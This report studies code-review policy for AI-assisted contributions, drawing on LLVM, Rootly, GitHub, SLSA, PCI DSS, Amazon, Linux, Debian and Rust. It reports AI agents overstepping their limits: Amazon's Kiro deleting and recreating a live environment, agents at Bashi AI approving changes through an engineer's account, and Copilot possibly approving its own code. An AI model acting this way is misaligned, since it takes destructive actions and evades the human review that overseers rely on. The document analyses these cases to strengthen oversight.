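LLVM, an open-source project that makes tools for building compilers, considered a size limit for AI-assisted work and then dropped it. *LLVM AI tool policy: start small, no slop* (Kleckner, 2025) proposed the limit in response to a growing number of poor AI-generated contributions during 2025. The draft policy encouraged new contributors to keep their first changes "below 150 additional lines of non-test code insertions" until they had gained expertise and the maintainers' trust. No software would have enforced this advice, and because it counted only insertions, a newcomer could have deleted 1,000 lines and stayed within the limit. Kleckner wanted an objective standard but called the number "completely arbitrary". He had picked it by looking over recent changes to the project.

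The draft also made contributors fully accountable for their work and encouraged them to disclose AI use. Maintainers could label a contribution "extractive" if it wasn't worth the time it took to review, and were then to stop engaging with it.

One developer who broadly supported the draft didn't want 150 lines to become a hard limit, or to have to count lines. He pointed out that a newcomer who works for a company might want to contribute far more code than that, after colleagues had already reviewed it several times. He also thought that starting small was good advice with or without AI, and belonged outside the AI policy.

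Other developers thought the problem was contributors' lack of understanding. One argued that an experienced contributor can check what an AI system writes, but a newcomer often can't and leaves the checking to the reviewer. By this reasoning, even a 140-line change burdens the reviewer if its author doesn't understand it. Some wanted to discourage newcomers from generating code with AI. One maintainer preferred a complete ban on AI-generated code, partly because neither the author nor the reviewer can tell whether it violates someone's license.

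That maintainer also worried that the "extractive" label could remove the reviewers most likely to stop a bad change. Suppose a company employee submits a poor AI-written change to three reviewers: two maintainers and a coworker whose management requires AI use. One maintainer applies the label, both maintainers withdraw, and the coworker approves the change. Another participant feared arbitrary rejections and asked for as many objective criteria as possible, which supports a numeric limit.

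The figure of 150 was still in the draft when cmtice (2025) commented on it on 24 October 2025 in *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it*. After feedback from several meetings, Kleckner announced a new draft, *LLVM AI tool policy: human in the loop*, which focused on having a human who understands the work well enough to answer questions about it, rather than on size. It required contributors to read and review all AI-generated code before asking anyone else to. They should never have to say, "I don't know, an LLM did it."

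One participant in the discussion pointed out a loophole that would let a contributor pass a reviewer's question to the AI system and post its answer. Another asked for a way to exempt tools that make narrow, routine repairs. A third noted that LLVM had long discouraged bulk automated changes without prior approval, even those made with a simple script.

Alex announced on behalf of the project's council that the council had found broad support for the proposal and accepted it. The notice *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* (2026) records that Kleckner closed the proposal on 16 January 2026. According to LLVM's commit message, the central requirement is a human author who attests to the value of each contribution.

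LLVM's AI Tool Use Policy advises newcomers to start with small contributions that they can fully understand, but it sets no numerical size limit. It also recommends making a change smaller, simpler or more useful to justify the time that reviewing it takes. The policy leaves maintainers to judge whether a change is worth that time because these factors are "impossible to weigh objectively".

LLVM replaced a limit on line count with a requirement that authors be able to answer questions about their changes. This seems a good exchange for a project that receives code from strangers, because a maintainer learns more from an author's failure to answer a question than from a line count. But a maintainer has to open the change and ask questions to apply the new requirement, whereas software can check a line count automatically.

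### Size and danger

Rootly, which sells incident-management software, enforced small changes for two years and then stopped. Rootly's *Why we got rid of our small-PR rule* argues that line count is a poor measure of what a change could break. A 12-line change to an index (a structure that speeds up searches) on a database table with 50 million rows may be high risk. A 3,000-line feature may be low risk if it alters no shared data and sits behind a feature flag, a switch that keeps merged code off until the team is ready. Rootly now labels each change by what would happen if it failed.

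Rewind, which sells data backups, takes the same position. *Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026) argues that adding an index to a huge table can lock it and take a service down, while 3,000 lines that a tool regenerates from an updated specification carry practically no risk. North therefore calls light review for small changes and heavy review for large ones "wrong in both directions". North credits Rootly with the idea, and InfoQ's *Rootly Drops Small PR Rule as Agentic AI Changes Code Review Economics* also describes Rewind as an adopter of Rootly's model. The two companies' posts are better read as one argument than as independent findings. Rootly gives no count of faults before and after it dropped its small-PR rule.

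Small edits can also do harm. *Stop trying to review AI's code faster* (Rousseau, 2026) describes an agent at Rootly that switched the wrong feature flag and broke a feature for hours in staging, the test copy of the product. A size limit would not have caught this error, because the agent changed only one setting.

But size also determines whether a person can read a change properly, so Rewind keeps a cap of about 10,000 lines. North calls this a limit on human attention and keeps it separate from the risk grade. A 3,000-line change to the code that controls which customers can see which data is both large and dangerous, and labeling it high-risk doesn't make it easier to read. It is a little odd that Rewind sends changes above the cap to a human reviewer, since North says that no person or machine can usefully hold that much in mind. Asking the author to split the change would follow more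 naturally from his reasoning.

Rootly's example of a harmless large change also depends on someone checking that the flag covers the new code. Its list of typical AI mistakes includes a flag that covers the normal path through the code but not the error path, and a reviewer would have to find that mistake among 3,000 lines. A size limit can keep changes readable, but a team needs a separate rule, applied by a person or a classifier, to pick out the 12-line change to the database.

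### Splitting a change

Rootly also complains about the results when authors comply with a size limit. It asked its agents for stacked changes, a series in which each part builds on the one before. Parts referred to code that wasn't in the main branch yet, and comments on the second part often depended on decisions in the fourth. Reviewers still had to understand the whole feature, but now across five browser tabs. In *Code review is theater now*, Bristowe gives the extreme example of a 40,000-line change split into 4,000 diffs of ten lines each. A reviewer could read every diff and still not know whether the whole change was right.

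A fault can also come from how the parts interact. Suppose one part makes the shop's price function return pence instead of pounds and corrects the checkout to match. Another part adds refunds, and its author assumes that the function still returns pounds. Each diff makes sense by itself, but together they refund customers a hundred times what they paid. The reviewer of the second part can catch this only if they know about the first.

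Splitting by purpose works better than splitting by length. The experiment in *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase et al., 2018) used a change that combined an enhancement with refactoring, which restructures code without altering what it does. Earlier research had found this mixture especially hard to review. The change had only about 100 lines in seven files, so it would have passed a 400-line limit. For this reason, Herrington's team also requires each change to deal with one behavior from start to finish, which a program can't check by counting lines.

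Feature flags can also help. Rootly uses them to make large changes safer, and LinearB's guide recommends using them to merge a large feature in small pieces that stay switched off until the last one is merged. In *You'll like it*, the blogger apenwarr advises breaking large AI-made changes into 500-line patches but concedes that some don't divide into small steps.

An author may also split a change just to get under the limit. An agent can cut a 1,200-line change into three of 400 lines in moments, splitting it wherever the line count reaches the limit. Automatically closing oversized changes gives authors the strongest reason to do this. If the three parts go to different reviewers, no reviewer sees the whole change. A team can count all open changes for the same task together, send the series to one reviewer and have that person look over the combined diff at the end. These precautions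 work, but they restore some of the reading the team wanted to avoid.

A limit also does little to reduce the total volume of code. At the firm where the number of changes per reviewer doubled, the median change after the surge had 61 lines, so a 400-line limit would not have affected most changes. The fifteen overloaded reviewers in the earlier example would have just as many lines to read each week in 93 changes of 400 lines as in 31 changes of 1,200. The limit would reduce their reading only if authors responded by submitting less code.

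## Second reviewers and senior sign-off

Many teams that limit the size of a change also have a rule about who must approve it. They require an approval from any second person, from an owner of the affected code, or from a more senior engineer. The senior engineer's approval is often a *sign-off*, a named person's statement that they accept responsibility for the change. These rules catch different mistakes, so they aren't just weaker and stronger versions of the same check.

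### What each rule can catch

Suppose an agent adds a cache to the online shop so that the checkout reads discount codes from memory instead of asking the database every time.

Requiring a second person to approve each change can catch mistakes the author has stopped seeing, such as code that compares the wrong two dates. It also prevents one person from altering the program alone. The rule is easy to follow because the reviewer needs no special knowledge, but two friends can satisfy it by routinely approving each other's work.

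An owner rule catches code that is sound by itself but wrong for the system around it. For example, an owner of the software that handles discounts knows two things the diff doesn't show: the finance team cancels leaked discount codes, sometimes within minutes, and the cache would keep accepting them for hours.

Senior sign-off is meant to catch poor judgment, such as a bad plan that the agent carried out well. A senior engineer might ask why the shop needs another cache, or what happens when a sale opens, the cache is empty and ten thousand customers hit the database at once. But senior engineers don't always know the code under review. One from the search team may know less about the discount code than the junior engineer who has maintained it for a year.

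A single approval can satisfy all these rules. If a senior engineer owns the discount code, her approval meets the requirements for a second person, an owner and a senior engineer. A team that adopts every rule may therefore still have only one person reading each change.

Senior sign-off is also the hardest of these rules to enforce. GitHub can count approvals and look up code owners, but it has no record of who is senior. A team can put its senior engineers in a group and use the required reviewer rule to require that group's approval for chosen files. But a rule for AI-assisted changes by junior engineers depends on the author's rank and on whether the author used AI. Software can get the rank from a staff list, but it often has to rely on the author to disclose AI use, and a developer who expects to wait three days for a senior engineer has a reason not to disclose it.

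### Who counts when an agent writes the code

An engineer asks an agent to write a discount cache, looks over the result and approves it. Her approval satisfies a one-approval rule if the agent counts as the author, since she is then the second reader. But if she counts as the author because she asked for the work and is responsible for it, nobody else has looked at the change.

If the person who described the task to the agent has read the diff, the change has had one reviewer, but not an independent one. She didn't write the lines, so she may spot wrong dates as easily as a colleague would. But if she forgot about cancelled codes when she described the task, the agent's code will match her description and she will miss the mistake in review. She probably also wants the feature finished.

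GitHub's current rule in effect treats a developer who asks Copilot for a change as the author of that change. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a repository requires approvals, the developer's own approval doesn't count toward the required number, and another reviewer must approve. An earlier version of the guidance stated more explicitly that a person who asks Copilot to create a pull request can approve it, but the approval won't count. Under a one-approval rule, a Copilot change therefore involves two people, like a hand-written one.

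The exclusion works only if the platform records who asked for the work. When the engineer runs an agent on her own laptop and submits the result under her own name, GitHub records her as the author, and authors can't approve their own pull requests. If an agent from another company submits the work through its own account, the team should test whether her approval counts as a colleague's. No rule about accounts can correctly count how many people approved a change if agents use a person's account to approve changes, as they did at Bashi AI.

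GitHub also allows its AI tool, Copilot, to serve as the second reviewer. By default, Copilot's reviews are comments and don't count as approvals, according to GitHub's guide to the feature. On 1 September 2026, GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* that administrators can let Copilot submit approvals that do count. This option is still in public preview, and administrators can restrict it to particular file paths. A new commit cancels Copilot's approval just as it cancels a person's.

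Five days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to bot-submitted changes, including those from Copilot's own coding agent. A team that requires one approval and turns on both features should check whether Copilot's approval counts on a change that Copilot wrote. If it does, the change could merge without anyone having looked at it, even the engineer who requested it.

### Independent review in security and payment standards

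Outside standards differ on how to count the people who approve a change. The strictest is SLSA, a framework of security levels for producing software. Level 4 of its *Source* track requires two "trusted persons", either the uploader and a reviewer or two reviewers, to agree to every change to a protected branch. A trusted person is a human whom the organization has authorized to propose and approve changes, so an agent can't be one of the two.

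If the engineer uploads the discount cache herself, she and one colleague are enough, but if the agent uploads it, two people have to review it, and she can presumably be one of them. GitHub's approval setting can't enforce this exactly. If it requires one approval, a colleague can let the Copilot change through even if the engineer never records hers. Requiring two means that two colleagues have to approve, because her approval doesn't count. To meet Level 4 without the second colleague, the team needs another way to check that she reviewed the change.

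SLSA's requirement is mainly meant to stop one person from slipping hostile code into a program. It allows exceptions for "trusted robots", automated tools whose identity and code no one person can influence. SLSA's examples are Dependabot, which updates dependencies, and bots that move code between repositories. A coding agent seems a poor candidate for this exception, because one engineer's prompt can determine what it writes.

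PCI DSS, the security standard for organizations that handle payment cards, is stricter about human code review than about automated review. WithPCI's copy of the standard permits manual review, automated review or a mixture. WithPCI's *6.2.3.1 If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software* lists the further conditions for manual review. The reviewer must be someone other than the "originating code author" and must know about review techniques and secure coding. Management must also review and approve the change before release.

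The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 6.2.3.1* interprets "management" to include anyone with formal responsibility for releases, even if they supervise no one, as long as they are neither the author nor the reviewer. Manual review therefore requires at least two people besides the author. Stanford's *Custom Application Code Change Reviews*, a policy written to comply with PCI DSS, repeats the conditions about the reviewer's independence and knowledge.

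A team might argue that the agent is the originating author, so the engineer who prompted it can serve as the reviewer. An assessor might not accept that argument, and it defeats the purpose of requiring an independent reviewer. A team could also avoid the question by switching to automated review, where that requirement doesn't apply.

SOC 2, the audit that Bashi AI was preparing for, calls for controlled approval of changes but doesn't require a second approver. The table shows how each rule applies if the engineer who prompted the agent is the change's only approver.

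| Rule | Is her approval enough? |
|---|---|
| GitHub, one required approval, change written by Copilot | No, another reviewer must approve |
| SLSA Level 4 | No, two people must agree |
| PCI DSS, manual review | No, management must also approve, and she may not qualify as the reviewer |
| PCI DSS, automated review | The clause on independent reviewers doesn't apply |
| SOC 2 | It depends on the control the company chose |

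### The Amazon case

The best-known example of senior sign-off for AI-assisted code is a rule that Amazon denies having introduced. In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app failed for nearly six hours. Customers couldn't check out, see prices or open their account details, and Amazon blamed a faulty software deployment. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports, citing the Financial Times, that there were four high-severity incidents in one week. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure, devoted the normally optional weekly operations meeting on 10 March to the problems and asked staff to attend.

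The Financial Times saw his email and a briefing note for the meeting. According to its report, which SoylentNews reposted, the note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning widespread damage, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The report also said that junior and mid-level engineers would now need engineers senior to them to sign off any AI-assisted change. The SoylentNews copy attributes this rule to Treadwell, but PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* attributes it to the briefing note. According to Roytburg, the Financial Times also reported that a reference to generative AI had disappeared from the meeting document before the meeting.

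Amazon published a rebuttal on 11 March (Quinn, 2026, *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*). It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the error do more damage than it should have. Amazon also denied reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the company specifically denied requiring senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers.

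Amazon therefore never confirmed the rule in these statements. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presents it as fact and omits the denial. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* includes Amazon's objection about the cause of the outages but still treats the extra senior reviews as something the company introduced. Anyone who cites Amazon as proof that large companies have adopted senior sign-off is relying on a contested news report.

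Amazon does seem to have tightened its deployment rules. Roytburg cites CNBC's account of an internal document in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for deployments to the most critical parts of the store. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems, during which engineers had to get two reviews and document their changes before deployment. As NDTV describes it, this rule depended on the system, not the author's rank. The sign-off rule may have been a proposal that Amazon dropped, or a measure for one group that the company didn't consider a new requirement for its engineers, but the public accounts don't establish which.

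By Amazon's account, there is no sign-off rule that could still be in force. A 90-day reset that began in March would have ended in June unless Amazon extended it. In October the company published *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, in which Terkowitz (2026) introduces a memo to its engineers. In the memo, Amazon declines to define good AI practice because any definition would probably look antiquated within a year. It prefers to judge engineers by long-term outcomes and calls counts of code changes and reviews deeply flawed measures. A permanent rule for AI-assisted changes would fit awkwardly with this approach, but it is unclear from the memo whether any team at Amazon has one.

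Whether senior sign-off would have prevented the outages depends on whose version is right. If Amazon's account is correct, a senior reviewer could have prevented the wiki incident only by seeing the engineer's plan in advance and knowing that the wiki was out of date. (Amazon says the cause was "unrelated to AI", which is a little strained because it also blames advice from an AI tool.) If AI-assisted changes had been causing incidents since the third quarter of 2025, as the deleted reference indicated, an experienced reviewer might have stopped some of them, but outsiders would need the incident reports to tell.

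Amazon did confirm a different second-person rule after an earlier incident. In December 2025, a cost-tracking tool for customers of AWS, its cloud division, went down for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed misconfigured access permissions rather than AI and said it had since added mandatory peer review for access to production (live) systems, which any peer can do. This is probably a better control than code review for an agent that can delete a live system, because the danger lies in the action and code review may come too late or never happen.

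### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers each catch half of all defects, independently of each other. Of 100 defects, the first reviewer misses 50 and the second catches half of those, so together they catch 75. In general, if each catches a share *d*, the pair catches 1 − (1 − *d*)².

Reviewers rarely miss defects independently, because they read the same description, trust the same tests and struggle with the same complicated code. The correlation between their misses, written ρ, is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when both reviewers miss the same defects. If each reviewer misses a share *m* of defects, the share both miss is *m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*). With *m* and ρ both at 0.5, that is 0.25 + 0.125, or 37.5% of defects. The second reviewer spends as much time as the first but raises the share caught only from 50% to 62.5%.

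Two reviewers' misses can be strongly correlated even if they never speak. Suppose half the defects are easy, with an 85% chance that any given reviewer catches them, and half are hard, with a 15% chance. Each reviewer catches 50% overall. Together they catch about 98% of the easy defects but only 28% of the hard ones, or 63% overall, compared with the 75% expected from simply multiplying their overall miss rates. Clean-looking AI-written code may contain more hard defects, in which case a second reviewer of the same type adds less than that simple calculation suggests.

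So far, each reviewer has been as careful as if working alone. If each relaxes because the other is there, the individual rate falls:

| Each reviewer catches | Pair catches, independent misses | Pair catches, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 62.5% |
| 40% | 64% | 52% |
| 30% | 51% | 40.5% |
| 20% | 36% | 28% |

If one careful reviewer catches 50% of defects, two independent reviewers do worse than that once each catches less than about 29%, because 1 − (1 − 0.29)² is roughly 0.5. Each would have to lose about two fifths of their usual effectiveness. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the break-even point rises to about 38%, which is a loss of about one quarter. The 50% is an assumed figure, but the calculation shows that a modest amount of slacking can cancel the benefit of a second reviewer when both tend to miss the same defects.

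### Do people relax when someone else is checking?

The bystander effect is people's tendency to do less when others could act instead. Meta tested for it in code review. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, suspected that changes assigned only to a team waited longer because each member left them to someone else. In an experiment with about 12,500 code authors, Meta assigned a recommended individual to some of these changes, and reviews of those changes finished much sooner.

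This is good evidence for naming a person, but it concerns waiting time, and a group that is slow to pick up a change can still read it carefully. The experiment also compared one named person with a group, whereas a two-approval rule usually produces two named people. Both know that the change can't merge without their approval, but each can still rely on the other to read it carefully.

*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections in Large Scale Software Development* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) measured defect detection in a commercial product. Inspections were randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers from a pool of 11 experienced developers, and either one team or two. Neither the number of reviewers nor the number of teams made a significant difference to how effectively the inspections found defects, although some arrangements took much longer. With so few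 developers, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. But if extra reviewers had caught defects independently, as in the simple calculation, four should have done far better than one.

Medicine has studied double checks for longer than software engineering has. Hospitals often require two nurses to check certain drugs before giving them to a patient. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose without seeing the first nurse's answer. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to conclude that double checking leads to fewer errors than single checking.

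Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) offer a likely reason in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*. They watched nurses give more than 5,000 doses of medicine to children in hospital. The nurses almost always did the required double checks, but rarely independently, and these checks made little difference to errors. Errors were less common when nurses double-checked a drug without being required to. They may have taken those checks more seriously because they had chosen to make them, but the checks were not randomly assigned, so the nurses or the drugs may also have differed.

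A second code reviewer usually knows what the first reviewer concluded, because the approval and comments are visible on the page. Copilot's reviews now also open with an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve. GitHub presents this assessment as an at-a-glance guide, but a person who reads it before the diff starts the review with Copilot's judgment already in mind.

A team can make the second reading more independent by having both reviewers write down their concerns before they look at each other's. It can also give them different questions, so that one might check what happens to cancelled discount codes while the other checks how the cache behaves under load. Each then knows that nobody else is covering their part, and they should be less likely to miss the same problems. SLSA Level 4 requires neither practice, and a merge gate that counts two approvals can't detect whether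 the reviewers followed them.

### The cost in senior engineers' time

Requiring a second reviewer for every change doubles the reading. The fifteen overloaded reviewers from the earlier example already had to read 496 lines an hour. With two readers per change, that would rise to 992, about four times the careful pace of 240. At that speed, each reviewer could quite plausibly miss so many more defects that adding a second reviewer would bring no benefit.

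Senior sign-off puts the extra work on fewer people. At the company that He and colleagues studied, each active developer merged 44.3 changes a month by the end of the study period, about 90% of them AI-written, with a median of 61 lines. At that rate, a team of twelve junior and mid-level engineers would merge roughly 480 AI-written changes a month. Reviewing a 61-line change at 240 lines an hour takes about fifteen minutes, so signing off on all of them would take about 120 hours a month. If three senior engineers shared the work, each would spend 40 hours on it, or a quarter of their working time.

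At the company's earlier pace of 21.2 changes a month, with a median of 35 lines, each senior would have needed about 12 hours to read everything the same twelve people wrote. Reviews probably take longer than estimated in both periods, because large changes raise the average size above the median and seniors also have to ask questions and wait for answers. The seniors' own changes need reviewers as well.

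Those hours come from people who already have the heaviest review loads, as Newman and colleagues found among their interviewees. In another experiment at Meta, Rigby and colleagues tested software that steered changes away from the busiest reviewers, with mixed results. Reviewers are often busy because they know the code best, so sending a change to somebody else can mean a worse review.

PC Gamer raised the same problem about Amazon, noting that the reported rule would add work at a company that had laid off more than 30,000 people since October 2025. One longtime employee described the daily workload as "untenable". One person's complaint can't show how much work sign-off would add, particularly if Amazon never introduced it, but the rule would clearly give senior staff more to read without reducing the number of changes.

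Three senior engineers who share 480 changes will probably start approving most of them on sight. Junior engineers may then check their own work less because a senior's name is on it. A team can avoid this by requiring an owner's approval for most sensitive code and reserving senior sign-off for changes where experience matters more than familiarity with the code. It can also involve senior engineers earlier. For example, a senior engineer can settle whether the shop needs another cache in a five-minute conversation before the agent writes anything.

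## Making the author answer for the code

Besides having second reviewers and senior engineers read a change, a team can make demands of its author before anyone else opens the diff. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman and colleagues call the work that a badly prepared change leaves to its reviewer "reviewability debt". Even if the code is correct, the reviewer has to find out what it is for, whether anyone tested it and who will maintain it. Requiring the author to provide this information returns that work to the person who chose to submit the change.

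### What the author does before asking for a review

Suppose an agent writes code that gives the online shop's customers free delivery on orders over £50. Before the developer who prompted it can ask for a review, her team requires her to:

1. read the whole diff herself (self-review)
2. put her name to it as author of record
3. disclose that an agent wrote the code
4. state what the code is meant to do
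5. show how she tested it

Self-review means that the reviewer is no longer the first person to read the code. At about fifteen minutes per change, a developer who merges 44 changes a month, as at the company that He and colleagues studied, would spend about eleven hours a month reading her own submissions. Unlike a reviewer's load, which grows with everybody's output, this load grows only with her own. If she can't find the time, she has to submit less. Self-review would therefore reduce how much code developers submit, which a size limit or a second reviewer would not, provided that people do it.

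Naming an author of record settles who answers the reviewer's questions and who repairs the code if it fails after the merge. This is easy when a developer has prompted an agent, but some agents start work unprompted. Docusign has one that watches its systems for signs of errors and passes the repair to a coding agent without an engineer's request, according to IT Brew's *How Docusign is leaning in on AI (and code review and champions)*. Unless a team assigns such a change to somebody, perhaps an owner of the affected code, the reviewer becomes the first person responsible for it. Robles and German (2026), in *You can contribute if you*, suggest that projects reject such submissions unless a human operator accepts accountability for them.

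Disclosure shifts the least work back to the author, because adding a label takes seconds. It mainly helps the reviewer decide where to look. One of Rahman's respondents asks which parts an AI system generated and which a person edited for this reason. Both papers describe disclosure as too weak by itself, since a label doesn't show that the author understands the code. Rahman and colleagues want a fuller record that also covers the checks the author ran, any assumptions not yet confirmed, and who will maintain the code.

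A stated intent gives the reviewer something to compare the code with. The developer might write that the £50 is what the customer pays after discounts. If the agent writes the description, it may instead accurately describe code that uses the price before discounts, and the reviewer will find that the description and the code agree. This is a good reason for developers to write descriptions themselves. Robles and German report that Jellyfin, an open-source media server, accepts AI-assisted code but prohibits AI-written text in descriptions and comments.

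Proof of testing saves the reviewer from running the code to see whether it works at all. But an agent can test an £80 order and a £20 order, and both tests can pass although nobody has tried an order of exactly £50. Docusign's guidelines address this with mutation testing, in which a tool makes small deliberate errors in the code and checks whether any test fails. If it changes "over £50" to "£50 or more" and every test still passes, the tests don't catch that mistake. Mutation testing can't show whether £50 was the right threshold, so it doesn't replace the stated intent.

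Docusign also requires authors to prove that they tested their code before review and to label changes made with AI. About five senior engineers wrote the guidelines with feedback from about 75 colleagues, roughly one per team. The company's technology chief says that AI has helped create around three quarters of its new code and that the engineer remains responsible for it. Docusign's example shows that a company with over 1,000 engineers can adopt such rules, but IT Brew gives no count of faults before and after the guidelines to show whether they work.

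### What four open-source projects require

Contributors to the Linux kernel end each submission with a "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that they have the right to submit the code under the project's license. Under the kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*, an AI agent must not add this line, because only a human can legally make the statement. The human who adds it must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution. This makes the line closer to the sign-off that companies ask of senior engineers, except that the submitter gives it.

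The same document requires an AI assistant that finds a bug to try to reproduce it (unless the bug is trivial), write a fix, check that the fix works and list whatever it could not test. The assistant must never send anything to the maintainers itself. The stated reason is that maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes.

The Linux kernel's disclosure rule, as shipped with Linux 7.0, called for an "Assisted-by" line on AI-assisted work, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The official page no longer includes this request, although a copy in another kernel source tree still does. Disclosure is still covered by the kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, which apply whenever a tool created a meaningful amount of a contribution. The guidelines say contributors should expect more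 scrutiny the more a tool generated. Contributors must be able to defend everything they submit, and if they can't, maintainers may reject the work without a detailed review. Sasha Levin, who pushed for the rules at a maintainers' meeting in 2025, promised to write them down but did not commit to enforcing them.

Debian, a volunteer project that assembles an operating system, voted on AI-assisted contributions in August 2026. *General Resolution* (2026) listed eight positions, from a ban to permission with few conditions. The winner, "Responsible Use of Generative AI", neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools. Under it, contributors should understand, review and test AI-assisted work, and are encouraged but explicitly not required to disclose it. Anyone planning large automated changes should seek agreement first, and a person must stay accountable for the process.

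Debian (2026) counted 425 votes. Members ranked the options, and the winner beat every other option in pairwise comparisons. The ban needed a three-to-one majority, but members ranked it below "none of the above" by 257 to 144. A milder proposal would have permitted AI-assisted work under certain conditions, including that contributors should disclose substantial AI use. It lost to the winner by 203 to 148, which suggests limited support for a disclosure rule, but the two proposals also differed in other ways.

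Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* objects that Debian added no new gate and relies on human review, which is among the first things to suffer when the volume of code grows. The objection is fair, since the resolution adds no new penalty for submitting code unread. But the resolution gives the first duty to review to the contributor, who doesn't have to work through a queue of other people's changes.

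The *AI Policy* of Asterisk, an open-source project for telephone systems, is more detailed. Authors should submit a change only if they can debug it themselves, and they must be open about AI use and summarize what the AI system generated. They must review the code until they understand every detail, but if there are parts they don't fully understand, they should add comments to their own change explaining how they checked that the code was correct. The second rule is more realistic, and it shows the reviewer where the change is weakest. If an author doesn't meet the conditions, the project may close the change without further review. The policy's rationale is that a reviewer with access to AI tools could generate the code more efficiently than by guiding an author who won't learn from the exchange.

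The team that maintains the compiler for the Rust programming language began with rules about what a reviewer can see. Its draft *Proposal* lists warning signs such as needlessly long descriptions, code that doesn't match its stated purpose, and evidence that the author misunderstands the change. An author may be unsure of a change but should say so. A reviewer who sees these signs can ask for a rework, shorten the description or close the change, without having to defend the decision at length. The signs also count against hand-written changes, so nobody has to prove that an AI system was involved.

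Nelson (2026), in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, writes that enforcement under that approach was inconsistent and that newcomers could not find the rules. Five Rust teams have since adopted a stricter policy, the Rust Project's *LLM Usage Policy*, for the project's main repository. Authors must now disclose AI-written code and find a willing reviewer before they submit it. They must review the code themselves before posting it and after each revision, and test every unusual case they or the reviewer can think of. If no tests exist for that part of the program, the author must write them or close the change. Most authors may not use AI-written code where a mistake could break the guarantees Rust makes about programs.

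| Policy | What the author must do | Disclosure of AI use | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Review all AI-generated code, sign off personally, be able to defend it | Expected if a tool made a meaningful part | Maintainers may reject it without detailed review |
| Debian | Understand, review and test | Encouraged | No new penalty |
| Asterisk | Be able to debug and explain the code | Required, with a summary | The project may close the change |
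| Rust compiler team's draft | Submit coherent work and admit doubts | Not mentioned | The reviewer may ask for a rework, edit the description or close the change |
| Rust's adopted policy | Arrange a reviewer, self-review and test thoroughly | Required | The reviewer may close the change; lying brings a warning, then possibly a ban |

The Rust policy also limits the total volume of AI-written changes. If they make up more than half of all merges in a six-week window, the project stops merging them until the share falls below half, and for at least ten days. Project members wanted a pause to discuss whether the experiment was working. Like the rest of the policy, the limit depends on authors disclosing their AI use.

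### What reviewers want from a newcomer

Project policies record what a community agreed to. The survey by Rahman and colleagues shows what individual reviewers say they would do. Its 239 respondents came from 31 countries, and 78.2% had reviewed at least ten AI-written changes. One question concerned a newcomer who appears to have used AI and may never return. Respondents could pick several responses:

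| Response | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Ask the newcomer to demonstrate understanding before review | 55.6% |
| Expect discussion of the problem before a change | 38.1% |
| Apply a stricter quality bar than for established contributors | 33.1% |
| No special handling | 16.7% |
| Close what looks like unmodified AI output | 12.6% |

More than four times as many respondents would ask the newcomer to show that they understand the change as would close it. Respondents also trusted what a newcomer did during the review more than reputation. A professional reply to first comments was rated highly influential by 82.4% and evidence of testing beyond "it works for me" by 81.2%, but only 23.4% gave that rating to an active GitHub profile. Before reviewing any AI-written change, 41.8% said they look for evidence that a known person will maintain the code, and 32.2% look for an explicit statement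 of ownership.

Robles and German found a similar preference in written policies when they examined 209 projects' rules on AI-assisted contributions. They used an AI system for a first classification, then checked every case by hand. They classed 34 projects as regulating AI use, and all 34 require contributors to understand what they submit. The *Tool-Generated Content Policy* of KiCad, a circuit board design program, lets the project's lead developers ask a contributor to explain how the code works. Under its adopted rule, LLVM also expects authors to be able to answer questions about their work.

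Another 42 of the 209 projects, or 20%, prohibit AI use. This share isn't directly comparable to the 12.6% of reviewers who would close AI output, because a ban applies to everybody, while the survey concerned one suspicious submission. Robles and German also drew partly on a hand-picked list with many bans, and they warn against using their figures to estimate how common each position is. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) found that 83.3% of 281 policies sampled from popular projects permit AI use.

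Of the 42 projects with a ban, 34 cite the burden on maintainers, which authors might reduce by reviewing and testing their own changes. But 24 cite uncertainty over copyright. For those projects, it isn't enough for authors to understand the code, because an author can explain every line of an AI-written change and still not know whether the model copied it from someone else's program.

### Signing without reading

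Adding a sign-off takes less effort than reading the code. Git, the kernel project's version-control program, can add the line automatically, and the line looks the same whether the developer spent fifteen minutes on the diff or none. At Bashi AI, agents submitted approvals through an engineer's account, and an agent with similar access could add a human's sign-off even though the kernel project prohibits it. Author duties therefore share a weakness with approvals, because software can check that the statement exists but not that it is true.

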